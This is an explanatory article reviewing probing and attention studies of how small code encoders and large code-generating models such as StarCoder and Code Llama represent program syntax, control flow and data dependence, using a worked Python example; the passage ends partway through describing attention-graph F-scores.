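# What large code-generating models know about program syntax and semantics, compared with small encoders

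## Code models, program structure and the gap found in small encoders

A code model is a neural network trained on source code, often alongside ordinary text. Programmers use code models to finish half-written lines, search a code base in plain English, look for bugs and write whole programs from a description. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which take in a program the same way as any other text, as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks).

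A compiler first parses a program's text into a tree according to the language's grammar, and this tree represents the program's syntax. It then works out the order in which statements may run, which statements depend on which, and what type of value each variable holds. These properties, which a compiler can establish without running the program, are usually called static semantics.

In 2021 and 2022, several research groups tested whether small code models such as CodeBERT represent program syntax and semantics internally. Most found that syntax was easy to recover from the models' internal states, and some reported that semantics was harder to recover. Today's code-generating models are far larger and mostly of a different type, so the finding may not apply to them. The strength of the original finding also depends on what the early studies measured.

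### One function and its structure

A short Python function, with its statements numbered, is enough to show the structures in question:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = a - 1      # (1)
    if c > b:      # (2)
        c = b      # (3)
    return c       # (4)
```

The function returns the smaller of `a - 1` and `b`. Its syntax tree, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
function f
├─ parameters: a, b
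└─ block
   ├─ assignment (1): c = [subtraction: a - 1]
   ├─ if (2)
   │  ├─ comparison: c > b
   │  └─ block
   │     └─ assignment (3): c = b
   └─ return (4): c
```

Control flow is the order in which the statements may run. Its graph has an edge from each statement to any statement that could run next: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 2 to 4, and 3 to 4. Two edges leave statement 2 because its condition may be true or false.

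Control dependence is a narrower relation, between a statement and the condition that decides whether it runs. In `f`, the only case is statement 3, which depends on statement 2. Statement 4 has a control-flow edge from statement 2 because it can run directly after it, but it has no control dependence on statement 2 because it runs whether or not the condition is true.

Data dependence links a statement to an earlier one that set a value it uses. Statement 2 depends on statement 1, which set `c`. Statement 4 depends on both 1 and 3, since either may have set the `c` that it returns. Statement 3 overwrites `c` without reading it, so it does not depend on 1. In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same relation, which they call data flow, but between occurrences of variables instead of statements. They point out that describing the language with a different grammar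 changes the syntax tree but not the data flow.

The last item is types, which Python does not require the programmer to declare. The code still narrows them down, because `a` must support subtracting 1 and `b` must be comparable with the result. If the caller passes two integers, `a`, `b` and `c` all hold integers throughout.

| Structure | In the function `f` |
|---|---|
| Control flow | 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4 |
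| Control dependence | 3 on 2 |
| Data dependence | 2 on 1; 4 on 1; 4 on 3 |
| Types | with integer arguments, `a`, `b` and `c` are integers |

Distance in the tree does not reliably show whether one token depends on another. In the comparison `c > b`, the tokens `c` and `b` are two edges apart, one up to their shared parent and one down. The `c` in `return c` is six edges from the `c` in statement 3, although it may take its value from there. A model could represent the tree exactly and still contain no information about where values come from, so syntax and semantics need separate tests.

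### Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders

A transformer is a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. Before the first layer, the vectors for all the occurrences of `c` in `f` differ only in their positional information. Each layer then mixes in information from other tokens, so the `c` in the return statement can end up with a very different hidden state from the `c` in statement 1.

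Attention heads do the mixing. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token on which it may draw, and adds up their contents in proportion to the weights. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *UniXcoder*, write the operation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the hidden states from the layer below, and d is the length of the vectors in one head. M has an entry for each pair of tokens, which is 0 if token i may use information from token j and minus infinity if it may not. The softmax function turns finite scores into positive weights and minus infinity into zero, and the weights add up to one.

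The three types of model differ in the contents of M. In an encoder, every entry is 0, so each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. In a decoder, the entries for later tokens are minus infinity, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An encoder-decoder treats its input as an encoder does and its output as a decoder does, except that each output token can also draw on the whole input. An encoder's hidden state for the `c` in statement 1 of `f` can therefore reflect the comparison and the return further down, while a decoder computes that hidden state only from `def f(a, b): c`.

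Encoders usually learn by masked language modelling, which hides some of the tokens, typically 15%, and trains the network to predict them from the context on both sides. If the hidden token is the `b` in statement 3, the network can use both the comparison before it and the return after it. Decoders learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones, by minimising −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the training text. A decoder can therefore write code by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it to the text.

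CodeBERT is the standard small encoder. Feng, Guo and colleagues (*CodeBERT*, 2020) trained its 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on GitHub functions in six programming languages, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. They used masked language modelling and replaced token detection, in which simple statistical models fill the masked positions with plausible tokens and CodeBERT labels every token in the sequence as original or replaced. If a replacement turned statement 3 of `f` into `c = a`, the correct label for that `a` would be "replaced".

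GraphCodeBERT is the same size, but during training it receives the data-flow graph as well as the code. Guo and colleagues hide the edges of a fifth of the variables and train the model to predict those edges. They also train it to predict which code token each variable in the graph stands for. Any later test of GraphCodeBERT on data flow therefore covers something it was trained on.

UniXcoder, which also has 125 million parameters, can run as any of the three types, and a marker at the front of the input selects which. Guo and colleagues trained it to predict masked tokens, next tokens and masked spans of several tokens. They also gave it a flattened syntax tree during training and had it generate the comment for a piece of code.

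CodeT5 is an encoder-decoder model from 2021. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) lists its training objectives as restoring masked spans, marking which tokens are identifiers (the names that programmers choose), restoring masked identifiers, and translating between code and text. *CodeT5+* (2023) describes a more flexible successor that can use its encoder alone for classification and search, and relies mainly on its decoder for code completion.

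The large decoders came soon after. Salesforce released CodeGen in 2022, the BigCode research collaboration released StarCoder in May 2023, and Meta released Code Llama in August 2023. Meta made Code Llama by training its general language model, Llama 2, further on code. StarCoder has more than a hundred times as many parameters as CodeBERT.

| Model | Year | Type | Parameters | Main training objectives |
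|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 2020 | Encoder | 125 million | Masked tokens; replaced token detection |
| GraphCodeBERT | 2020 | Encoder | 125 million | Masked tokens; data-flow edges; matching variables to tokens |
| CodeT5 | 2021 | Encoder-decoder | 60 or 220 million | Masked spans; identifiers; code to text and back |
| UniXcoder | 2022 | Any of the three | 125 million | Masked tokens and spans; next token; matching code fragments; comments |
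| CodeGen | 2022 | Decoder | 350 million to 16 billion | Next token |
| CodeT5+ | 2023 | Encoder-decoder | 220 million to 16 billion | Masked spans; next token; matching text to code |
| StarCoder | 2023 | Decoder | 15.5 billion | Next token, including filling gaps |
| Code Llama | 2023 | Decoder | 7, 13 and 34 billion; 70 billion from 2024 | Next token, with gap-filling in some sizes |

Researchers can study a model's hidden states only if they can obtain its weights. Karmakar and Robbes therefore had to leave out Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. For the same reason, most of the evidence concerns open models from 2022 to 2024, which newer systems have long since surpassed at writing code.

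### How a probe works

These studies mainly use probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input and predict some property of the code. Training updates the probe while the model's weights stay frozen. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, introduced dedicated probing studies to this field, following a practice already common in work on human language.

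The procedure in their 2023 follow-up is typical. For each property, the researchers collected 10,000 Java methods and labelled them automatically, for example with a tool that measures complexity. They ran every method through the frozen model and stored the hidden states from each layer. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on 60% of the examples, used another 20% to adjust settings, and scored it on the last 20%. The probe only weights the numbers in a hidden state and adds them up. Since it never receives the source text, it can succeed only if the hidden states carry the property in some form.

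The classifier is deliberately simple because a large one might learn to solve the task from scratch, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. A linear classifier needs the information to be more or less explicit in the model's representations already.

For relations such as data dependence, the probe takes the hidden states of two tokens, joined into one long vector. In `f`, the `c` in statement 4 and the `c` in statement 3 would get the label "dependent", while the `c` in statement 3 and the `c` in statement 1 would get "not dependent". Thousands of such pairs from other functions make up the training set.

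Researchers also have to choose the readout, meaning the layer, the token position and the kind of classifier. Karmakar and Robbes used a single summary token, which BERT-style encoders place at the start of the input. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, averaged over all tokens when the property concerned a whole snippet. The choice matters more for decoders, because a token at the start of the input cannot use information from later tokens, so its hidden state is useless as a summary.

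A raw probing score means little without a baseline. Possible baselines are chance, a model of the same design trained only on English text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and a network with random weights. Even with all three, a high score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and critics of probing dispute how much one can infer from a low score.

Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, and some studies therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no question it combines the four possible outcomes:

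MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of tokens with a data dependence and 100 without. The probe finds 80 of the real dependences and misses 20, and it rejects 70 of the other pairs and wrongly accepts 30. Its accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its MCC is (5,600 − 600) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90), or about 0.50. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

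Accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) diverge when the classes are imbalanced. Karmakar and Robbes point out that in one of Troshin and Chirkova's tests, a probe that always gave the most common answer would be right 90% of the time. Its MCC would be 0 by convention. On balanced data, the MCC is close to twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures give nearly the same information.

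### What the early studies found

The evidence is stronger for syntax than for semantics. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) measured how often strong attention weights in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT joined two tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree, leaving out adjacent tokens. In CodeBERT's best head, 67.25% of the strong weights did so. They then trained a linear map to make the distance between two tokens' hidden states match the number of edges between those tokens in the tree. On Python code, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.85 for CodeBERT and 0.86 for GraphCodeBERT. It was 0.60 for the vectors that enter CodeBERT's first layer, before attention mixes information between tokens.

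A set of distances does not capture a full syntax tree, which also has labels such as "assignment" or "comparison" on its inner nodes. Hernández López, Sánchez Cuadrado and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover the full tree. Their probe projects each hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, onto a 128-dimensional space. There, the widest gap between neighbouring tokens marks the topmost split in the tree, and repeating the step on either side of the gap gives the remaining splits. The probe also learns a vector for each label and picks the nearest match.

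The recovered trees were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrongly added and missed parts. GraphCodeBERT reached 0.75 on Python. A version of CodeBERT with random weights in its layers reached 0.37, so the probe alone does not explain GraphCodeBERT's score.

RoBERTa, however, which was trained on English text, reached 0.68 in the same test, so training on code accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.75. This is possibly because brackets, colons and similar marks reveal much of a program's structure. Troshin and Chirkova supported this by masking different parts of the code before probing PLBART, a small encoder-decoder. Masking keywords such as `if` and `for` made little difference, but masking punctuation lowered the scores in almost every task and brought PLBART down to about the level of text-only BERT, or below it. The syntactic knowledge that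 probes measure may therefore depend heavily on punctuation, though a compiler's parser depends on it too.

Neither Wan and colleagues nor the AST-Probe study tested semantics. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave control flow and data flow to future work.

Karmakar and Robbes ran four probing tests in 2021 on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, BERT and a smaller encoder named CodeBERTa. In the test they called syntactic, the task was to identify which of 20 node types a token had in the syntax tree, and the best model was right 92.55% of the time. In the test they called semantic, the task was to detect snippets with a misspelled type name, such as `flaot` for `float`. The best score was 97.20%, slightly higher than on the syntactic test.

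But detecting a misspelling takes no knowledge of what a program does. The most semantic of the four tests, in the compiler writer's sense, was classed under "structure". The task was to give a method's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through its control-flow graph. In `f` that number is 2, because one path goes through statement 3 and one goes around it. There were ten possible answers, and GraphCodeBERT got 46.70% right. BERT, which was trained on English, got 42.65%, more than either of the other two code models.

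Troshin and Chirkova did the most extensive testing. They wrote eight tests and ran them on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5, BERT and a small decoder, CodeGPT2. In one syntax test, a probe had to predict the path from the root of the tree to a token. For the `c` in `return c` in the tree above, the path is second child, third child, first child. The researchers kept only the 15 most common paths. Given hidden states from CodeT5's encoder, the probe was wrong in 1.3% of cases.

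For data flow, the probe received two tokens and classified whether the value of one came from the other, was computed from it, or neither. The error rose to 16.1%, about twelve times as high, with the same model and the same collection of Java methods. No other result published in these two years comes as close as this comparison to showing a gap between syntax and static semantics.

Another of their semantic tests produced no gap. The researchers inserted a statement that prints a variable, either where the variable exists or where it does not. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of scope, which compiler writers treat as semantics. The error with CodeT5's encoder was 1.4%, nearly the same as for the syntax test. CodeT5's training on identifiers may have helped.

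The worst result came from a test on 934 answers to a single programming contest problem, 550 of them correct. The probe misjudged whether an answer was correct in 22.8% of cases. All the models, including BERT, did about equally well, and none did much better than a classifier that only counted which tokens occur. Troshin and Chirkova's conclusion that code models lack a deeper semantic understanding rests largely on this test and a readability test with 200 examples.

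### How firm the gap was

Of the four studies, two tested only syntax, and one tested semantics but mislabeled it. The fourth, by Troshin and Chirkova, did not test control-flow edges, control dependence or variable types, so half or more of what static semantics covers had gone unexamined by the end of 2022. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) criticized this gap in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, where they set out to test those structures in larger models as well.

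Where both sides had scores, they were hard to compare. The odds of guessing correctly differ between naming one of 20 node types, picking a complexity from 0 to 9 and answering yes or no. A crude correction is to rescale each score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On that scale, the 2021 study's scores are 92% for node types, 94% for misspelled types and 41% for complexity. The complexity score is still low, but it does not clearly show whether the hidden states encode the edges between statements. A probe can get the right answer without any information about those edges, by counting words such as `if` and `while`, and it can fail because the hidden states do not hold exact counts.

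The 2023 follow-up makes the second explanation more likely. Karmakar and Robbes extended their tests to 15 properties and eight code models. On complexity and similar tasks, the probes recognised a count of zero much better than any other number. They could detect whether something was absent and roughly whether there was a little or a lot of it. The weakness is in counting, so it would also show up for a purely syntactic quantity. The lowest score, 24.0%, was for such a quantity, the number of different operators in a method.

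The follow-up also ranked the properties differently, concluding that models represent semantic properties better than structural ones, with control flow again classed as structural. The ranking depends partly on the format of the tests. When one keyword was swapped for another of the same kind, such as `double` for `int`, the best model noticed in 65.0% of cases, against 50% for guessing. On the crude scale that is 30%, slightly below the 33% for complexity. BERT scored 61.5% on the same test, which comes close to testing knowledge of types, so there was little evidence that training on code had helped.

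Scores also varied with the choice of data. GraphCodeBERT scored 46.70% on cyclomatic complexity in 2021 and 36.8% in 2023. The ten-way question was nominally the same, but the 2023 test used a new sample of Java methods that left out the most trivial ones. This drop of about ten points is larger than the difference between any two models in the 2021 test.

The comparison between 1.3% and 16.1% is more robust because the model and code stayed the same, but it depends partly on the use of a linear classifier. When Troshin and Chirkova repeated their tests with a small neural network instead, most results barely changed, but data flow improved clearly. Part of the gap therefore reflects how the models store the information, since a linear classifier can read a token's tree position more easily than the link between two variables. This fits the modest claim that small encoders make syntax easier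 to read than data dependence, but gives little support to the stronger claim that they lack semantics.

These studies hardly cover decoders. Troshin and Chirkova tested one, CodeGPT2, which had 117 million parameters and was worse than the encoders at detecting misused variables. They attribute this to the fact that it can use only the preceding code. They also probed the encoder and decoder of CodeT5 separately. The error on data-flow edges was 16.1% with the encoder and 23.0% with the decoder, and the error on misused variables was 4.6% and 17.6%.

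Karmakar and Robbes planned to include CodeGen in their 2023 study but dropped it, along with the other decoders they tried, because the scores were poor. They suggested that decoders may be harder to probe with methods made for encoders. They also suggested that CodeGen may not have learned to identify clearly where a function ends, because it was trained on a continuous stream of files, while every test used a single function.

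## Probes on StarCoder and Code Llama that show little gain from scale

In the 2024 revision of *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma and colleagues ran the same probes on four small code models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and the encoder of CodeT5) and three much larger ones (StarCoder, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+). The larger models had no "massive advantage" on these probes, and syntax remained easier to read from the hidden states than semantics.

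The result is surprising because the larger models are much better at programming. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that its model solved 33.6% of the Python exercises in the HumanEval test on the first attempt, more than any other open model in the comparison. CodeBERT does not write programs. If StarCoder's ability came with a more explicit representation of control flow and dependences, one would expect the probes to show a large difference.

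Smaller increases in model size had not helped much either. Troshin and Chirkova compared versions of CodeT5 with 60 and 220 million parameters, and versions of PLBART with 140 and 400 million. The larger versions did better on three tests involving variables, but about the same on most others. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) concluded that models with billions of parameters encode less about code than smaller ones.

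### How the probes worked

The 2024 study grew out of *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which probed only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both studies used Java250, a collection of 75,000 Java programs, and POJ-104, a collection of about 52,000 C and C++ programs. The 2024 study probed the three large models on the Java programs only.

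The researchers first standardized every program's layout with automatic formatters. A parser then produced the syntax tree, and Joern, a static analysis tool, produced graphs of control flow, control dependence and data dependence. These trees and graphs supplied the correct answers for the probes.

Next, the researchers ran the programs through each frozen model and took the hidden states from every layer. They included layer 0, which consists of the token vectors before any attention has mixed them. A statement such as `c = a - 1` has several tokens, so it has several hidden states at each layer. Ma and colleagues call such a group of tokens a span. They combined the hidden states of a span into a single vector by attention pooling:

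s = Σ αₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, and αₜ is a weight that a small trainable layer computes for it. The pooled vector has the same length however many tokens the span contains. To test for a relation between two spans, the researchers fed both pooled vectors to a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine its inputs non-linearly. They repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

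Ma and colleagues used a non-linear classifier, so their results avoid the objection that part of the gap Troshin and Chirkova found came from using a linear one. They also probed every layer, so they are less likely to have missed the layer that holds the information.

But a stronger probe makes baselines more important. In the 2022 study, Ma and colleagues compared CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with copies that had random weights. On one of the syntax tests, training improved the scores at layer 0 by only about 3% to 6%, though the benefit grew in deeper layers. The 2024 version reports no such baseline for StarCoder, Code Llama or CodeT5+, so we don't know how much the probe itself contributed to their scores.

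### The two syntax tests

Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid treating distance in the syntax tree as a measure of syntax. In their example, CodeBERT's vectors for two variables in the same comparison were 85.45 apart, while its vectors for one variable in two different statements were 65.78 apart. In the tree, however, the first pair was closer, with two edges between them compared with four for the second. The example shows why a direct classification of tokens is easier to interpret, but it is not a strong argument against Wan and colleagues, who trained a linear map before measuring distances instead of using the raw vectors.

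For the first test, syntax node pair prediction, the researchers divided the syntax tree into units, each holding one complete expression or statement, and trained the probe to tell whether two nodes came from the same unit. In the function `f` from the previous section, the `c` and the `a` in `c = a - 1` are in the same unit, but that `c` and the `b` in `c = b` are not.

Tokens in the same unit usually stand close together, so a probe can get many answers right from token positions alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022. The test is therefore fairly easy, and a high score is weak evidence that a model represents the whole tree.

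The second test, token syntax tagging, is harder because it has many possible labels: 36 for Java and 33 for C and C++, before the researchers removed the rare ones. Each label gives a token's role in its context. A parser would mark the `c` in both `c > b` and `return c` as an identifier, but in this test the correct label is "binary expression" for the first and "return statement" for the second. Position is much less useful here, since the same token can have different roles in neighbouring lines.

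### The two semantic tests

In semantic relation prediction, each span is the code of one node in a program graph, usually a statement. The probe receives two spans and must decide whether the graph has an edge between them. Ma and colleagues trained separate probes for control flow, control dependence and data dependence. For the four statements of `f`, the correct answers are as follows:

| Pair of statements | Control flow | Control dependence | Data dependence |
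|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 and 3 | no | no | no |
| 1 and 4 | no | no | yes |
| 2 and 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 and 4 | yes | no | no |
| 3 and 4 | yes | no | yes |

No two columns are the same, so a model could do well on one relation and badly on another. Statements 1 and 3 are a useful negative example because they share the variable `c` but have none of the three relations.

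Simple clues also help more with some relations than with others. Control dependence always involves a condition, so a probe can reject any pair without an `if`, a loop or a similar construct. In `f`, this leaves only the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 2–4. For data dependence, a probe can reject pairs that share no variable. The wording of the statements gives no comparable clue to control flow. Neighbouring statements often run one after the other, but the exceptions occur where the program branches or loops.

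The other semantic test, semantic propagation, was meant to cover longer chains of dependence, such as when a program declares a variable in its first line and uses it hundreds of lines later. The correct answer is "yes" if both statements are in the dependence graph and "no" if one is outside it. In `f`, the control dependence graph contains only statements 2 and 3, so the answer is "yes" for the pair 2–3 and "no" for the pair 2–4.

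This definition makes the task a weaker test of long chains than intended. One statement of each pair is in the graph by construction, so the probe only has to detect whether the other takes part in any dependence. The data dependence graph of `f` contains all four statements, so even the pair 1–3 would count as positive, although no value passes between them. A line such as `print("done")` would be outside the graph, and a probe could recognise it because it uses no variable.

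None of the four tests covers types. The 2022 study included a test in which the probe inferred a variable's type, but the 2024 version left it out, so the 2024 comparison of small and large models covers only control flow and the two kinds of dependence.

### Scores from layer to layer

On syntax node pairs, the four small models reached an MCC above 0.70 in various layers, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 85% if the classes are balanced. They did best between layers 2 and 4 of 12. The three large models did best at layers 4 and 5, although Code Llama has 32 layers and StarCoder has 40. Probes can thus easily read which tokens belong together after a few layers of every model, and the large models' additional layers do not improve the result.

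The scores generally declined in the layers after the peak. Ma and colleagues suggest that deeper hidden states hold more kinds of information, which makes syntax less prominent. The score rose strongly again in the last layer of StarCoder and Code Llama, which supports their explanation. Each layer computes its output from the layer below it, without going back to the program text, so the layer below the last must still have held the syntax in some form, and its lower score shows a limit of the probe.

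Token tagging scores, by contrast, generally rose with depth, and CodeT5 peaked around layer 10 of 12. This makes sense because a token's role becomes clear only after attention has mixed in information from the tokens around it. The small models did better than the large ones at token tagging, so scale seems to have made this aspect of syntax harder to read.

The probe results do not mean that the large models know less syntax. In a security test in *StarCoder*, StarCoderBase, the model before additional training on Python, wrote 1,000 pieces of code in C and Python. In ordinary completion, 85.5% were syntactically valid, and 98.7% were valid when the model could also use the code after the gap. A model can hardly write valid code this often without tracking the role of each token in some way.

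The width of the hidden states may partly explain the low tagging scores. A hidden state has 768 numbers in CodeBERT, 4,096 in Code Llama and 6,144 in StarCoder. Ma and colleagues suggest that the wider vectors contain so much information that the syntactic part is hard to pick out. Alternatively, the probe may simply be harder to train, because it has eight times as many inputs for StarCoder as for CodeBERT.

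Semantic scores were lower than syntactic ones. Of the three semantic relations, control dependence was the easiest to recover, followed by data dependence and then control flow. CodeBERT reached an MCC above 0.60 for both kinds of dependence, although it was never trained on dependence graphs. Among the small models, CodeT5 scored highest on control and data dependence, and GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead on control flow. UniXcoder fell behind the others after layer 7.

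Ma and colleagues take the low control-flow scores as a sign that models struggle with execution order. The clues described above could also explain the scores. A probe can use keywords to detect control dependence and shared names to detect data dependence, but detecting control flow requires more knowledge of the branches. The ranking would then reflect how much the clues help the probe with each relation.

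The semantic propagation results also make it less certain that control dependence is easier than data dependence. On that test, the four small models did better with data dependence, the reverse of the order for single edges, so the ranking depends on the test.

In the large models, the shallow layers gave the best results on both semantic tests. StarCoder's scores on single edges fell considerably in the deep layers, more than those of Code Llama or CodeT5+. Ma and colleagues also note that the three relations are easier to observe in the shallow layers of the large models than in the small models. The large models may therefore have had an advantage here, but it was small enough that the researchers reported no significant improvement overall.

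Ma and colleagues state that a poor probe score does not mean the information is absent from the model. In their view, a probe can only show how observable a property is, and they think the large models have likely learned all three semantic relations in a form that is hard to read. Their results are strong evidence that scale did not make program structure much more explicit in the hidden states, but much weaker evidence that large models know no more about programs than small ones.

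### The encoder and decoder of CodeT5+

StarCoder is larger than CodeBERT and is a decoder rather than an encoder, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. CodeT5+ has both an encoder and a decoder, which can be compared within the same model. The *CodeT5+* paper reports that the 770-million-parameter version was trained from scratch, with both halves trained together. This makes it better suited to the comparison than the versions with 2 billion parameters or more, whose decoders started from existing CodeGen models.

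The encoder and decoder gave very different results. Each has 24 layers, and Ma and colleagues numbered them in one sequence, so the decoder begins at layer 25. Scores dropped sharply at the boundary between the two, though they quickly recovered afterward on token tagging. The drop was larger for semantic propagation than for single edges in the program graphs.

The encoder-decoder design explains part of the drop. The decoder starts from plain token vectors rather than the encoder's last hidden states, and it brings in the encoder's results through attention. Its first layer is therefore more like the encoder's first layer than like layer 24, so low scores there are expected. The quick recovery on token tagging fits this explanation.

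Ma and colleagues attribute the loss on longer dependences to the decoder's tokens being unable to draw on later ones. At statement 1 of `f`, a decoder cannot represent the links to statements 2 and 4, but the probe also receives the hidden states of the other statement in the pair. By the end of `return c`, the decoder has read everything needed to establish all the relations in `f`. It can represent each link only at the later end, while an encoder can represent it at both ends.

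The restriction may therefore make a relation harder to recover, but not impossible. It is even less of an obstacle in CodeT5+, because the decoder can use the encoder's output for the whole program. Another possible cause is that the encoder and decoder have different roles. Troshin and Chirkova found that decoder halves did worse than encoder halves, or about equally well, on almost all their tests. They suggest that an encoder learns rich representations because the decoder relies on them. The decoder is trained to produce the next token, which gives it no similar reason to make the program's structure explicit.

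### Attention heads and control dependence

Ma and colleagues also examined the attention weights without a probe. For each statement, they split the program's other tokens into those that had a given relation to it and those that did not, and compared the weights that each head gave to the two groups. They counted a head as "semantic" for that relation if it gave significantly more weight to the related tokens across the sample (one-sided paired t-test, p < 0.01).

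The totals need one correction before the counts can be turned into percentages. Ma and colleagues give Code Llama 960 attention heads, but they also report 977 semantic heads for data dependence in C and C++. The configuration file for the 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models, lists 32 layers with 32 heads each. The correct total is therefore 1,024. With that total, the shares of heads that passed the test are:

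| Model | Heads | Control dependence, Java / C and C++ | Control flow, Java / C and C++ | Data dependence, Java / C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 45% / 65% | 90% / 98% | 92% / 80% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 144 | 49% / 60% | 94% / 97% | 94% / 86% |
| UniXcoder | 144 | 35% / 31% | 69% / 57% | 16% / 40% |
| CodeT5 encoder | 144 | 53% / 63% | 90% / 89% | 77% / 83% |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 384 | 52% / 66% | 82% / 83% | 64% / 54% |
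| CodeT5+ decoder | 384 | 0% / 0% | 97% / 89% | 83% / 38% |
| StarCoder | 1,920 | 0% / 0% | 71% / 96% | 65% / 99% |
| Code Llama 7B | 1,024 | 0% / 0% | 41% / 81% | 10% / 95% |

No head in the CodeT5+ decoder, StarCoder or Code Llama passed the test for control dependence on either the Java or the C and C++ collection. In the CodeT5+ encoder, 199 heads passed on Java and 252 on C and C++.

With a threshold of 0.01, about one head in a hundred, or about 19 in StarCoder, should pass by chance even if no head distinguishes between related and unrelated tokens. A count of zero therefore suggests that the heads consistently gave less weight to the control-dependent tokens than to the others, which is how Ma and colleagues describe the decoders' weights.

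An obvious explanation is that a decoder cannot use later tokens. For the control dependence in `f`, the tokens of `c = b` can attend to `if c > b`, but the attention weights from `if c > b` to `c = b` are exactly zero.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same restriction removes one of the two directions from every link in `f`, whether the link stands for control flow, control dependence or data dependence. For example, statement 1 cannot draw on statements 2 and 4, which use its value, and statement 3 cannot draw on the return that follows it. Yet 1,372 of StarCoder's heads passed the test for control flow on Java, and 1,253 passed for data dependence.

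Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders concentrate on local information because they have to predict the next token, while overall structure is more useful to encoders. Together with decoders' inability to attend to later tokens, this could explain the zeros. Control-flow neighbours are usually adjacent, and statements with a data dependence share a variable name, so heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens or repeated names would pass both tests. A condition, however, may be many lines above the last statement it governs. An encoder can still pass the test because the condition can attend to the block directly below it. A decoder can attend only from the statement back to the condition, which has to compete for attention with all the text in between. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

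The zeros do not show that decoders lack information about control dependence. The probes read control dependence best, so a low number of heads does not imply a low probe score. Even in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, fewer heads passed for control dependence than for the other two relations. A model can also pass information along in steps, for example from a condition to the punctuation after it and then to the statements below, so no head would need to give much weight to the condition itself.

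The samples also differed greatly in size. Ma and colleagues used more than 10,000 inputs for the small models but only 100 for the large ones. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two groups of weights, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and n is the number of inputs. To pass the threshold with 10,000 inputs, the average difference has to be only about 0.023 standard deviations. With 100 inputs, it has to be about 0.24, ten times as large. A head with a slight preference could therefore count as semantic in CodeBERT and fail in StarCoder.

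This difference makes it unsafe to compare the percentages of small and large models, but it does not explain the zeros. More than half of the CodeT5+ encoder's heads passed the same test with 100 inputs.

With so few inputs, the large models' other counts may also depend heavily on the sample. On data dependence, 100 of Code Llama's heads passed for Java and 977 for C and C++. This difference is hard to attribute to the languages alone, since StarCoder's count rose only from 1,253 to 1,892 and the CodeT5+ decoder's fell from 318 to 146.

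Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that the same heads often passed in both collections, and concluded that models share some attention patterns across programming languages. Code Llama's results on control flow support this conclusion, since 96% of the heads that passed on Java also passed on C and C++, compared with 81% of all heads. For data dependence, the overlap was 81%, which is less than a random selection of heads would be expected to produce, because 95% of all Code Llama's heads passed on C and C++.

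## Attention studies that find less code structure in larger models

Ma and colleagues found little advantage in size, but Anand, Verma and colleagues conclude in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million. They examined encoders such as CodeBERT, encoder-decoders such as CodeT5 and a decoder they call CodeGen. The models ranged from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and all processed the same 3,000 Python functions, without comments or documentation.

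The researchers compared each model's attention weights with graphs of the program and clustered the hidden states of pairs of tokens. The smaller models' attention matched the graphs better. In the clustering, however, the largest model did no worse than the smaller ones on data flow.

### Turning attention weights into a graph

For a program with n tokens, each attention head produces an n × n table of weights called the attention map. Row i holds token i's weights for all n tokens. Tokenizers often split a name such as `col_offset` into pieces, so Anand and colleagues average the pieces' weights into one value per name. They then choose a threshold and link two tokens wherever the weight exceeds it. Every link counts the same, however far its weight is above the threshold.

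They scored the result against two graphs derived from the program. The syntax graph links tokens that belong to the same small part of the syntax tree, a criterion from Wan and colleagues. The data-flow graph links two variables when the value of one comes from the other, as in the training of GraphCodeBERT.

Precision is the share of the head's links that also appear in the program's graph. Recall is the share of the program's links that the head has found. The F-score combines them:

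F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

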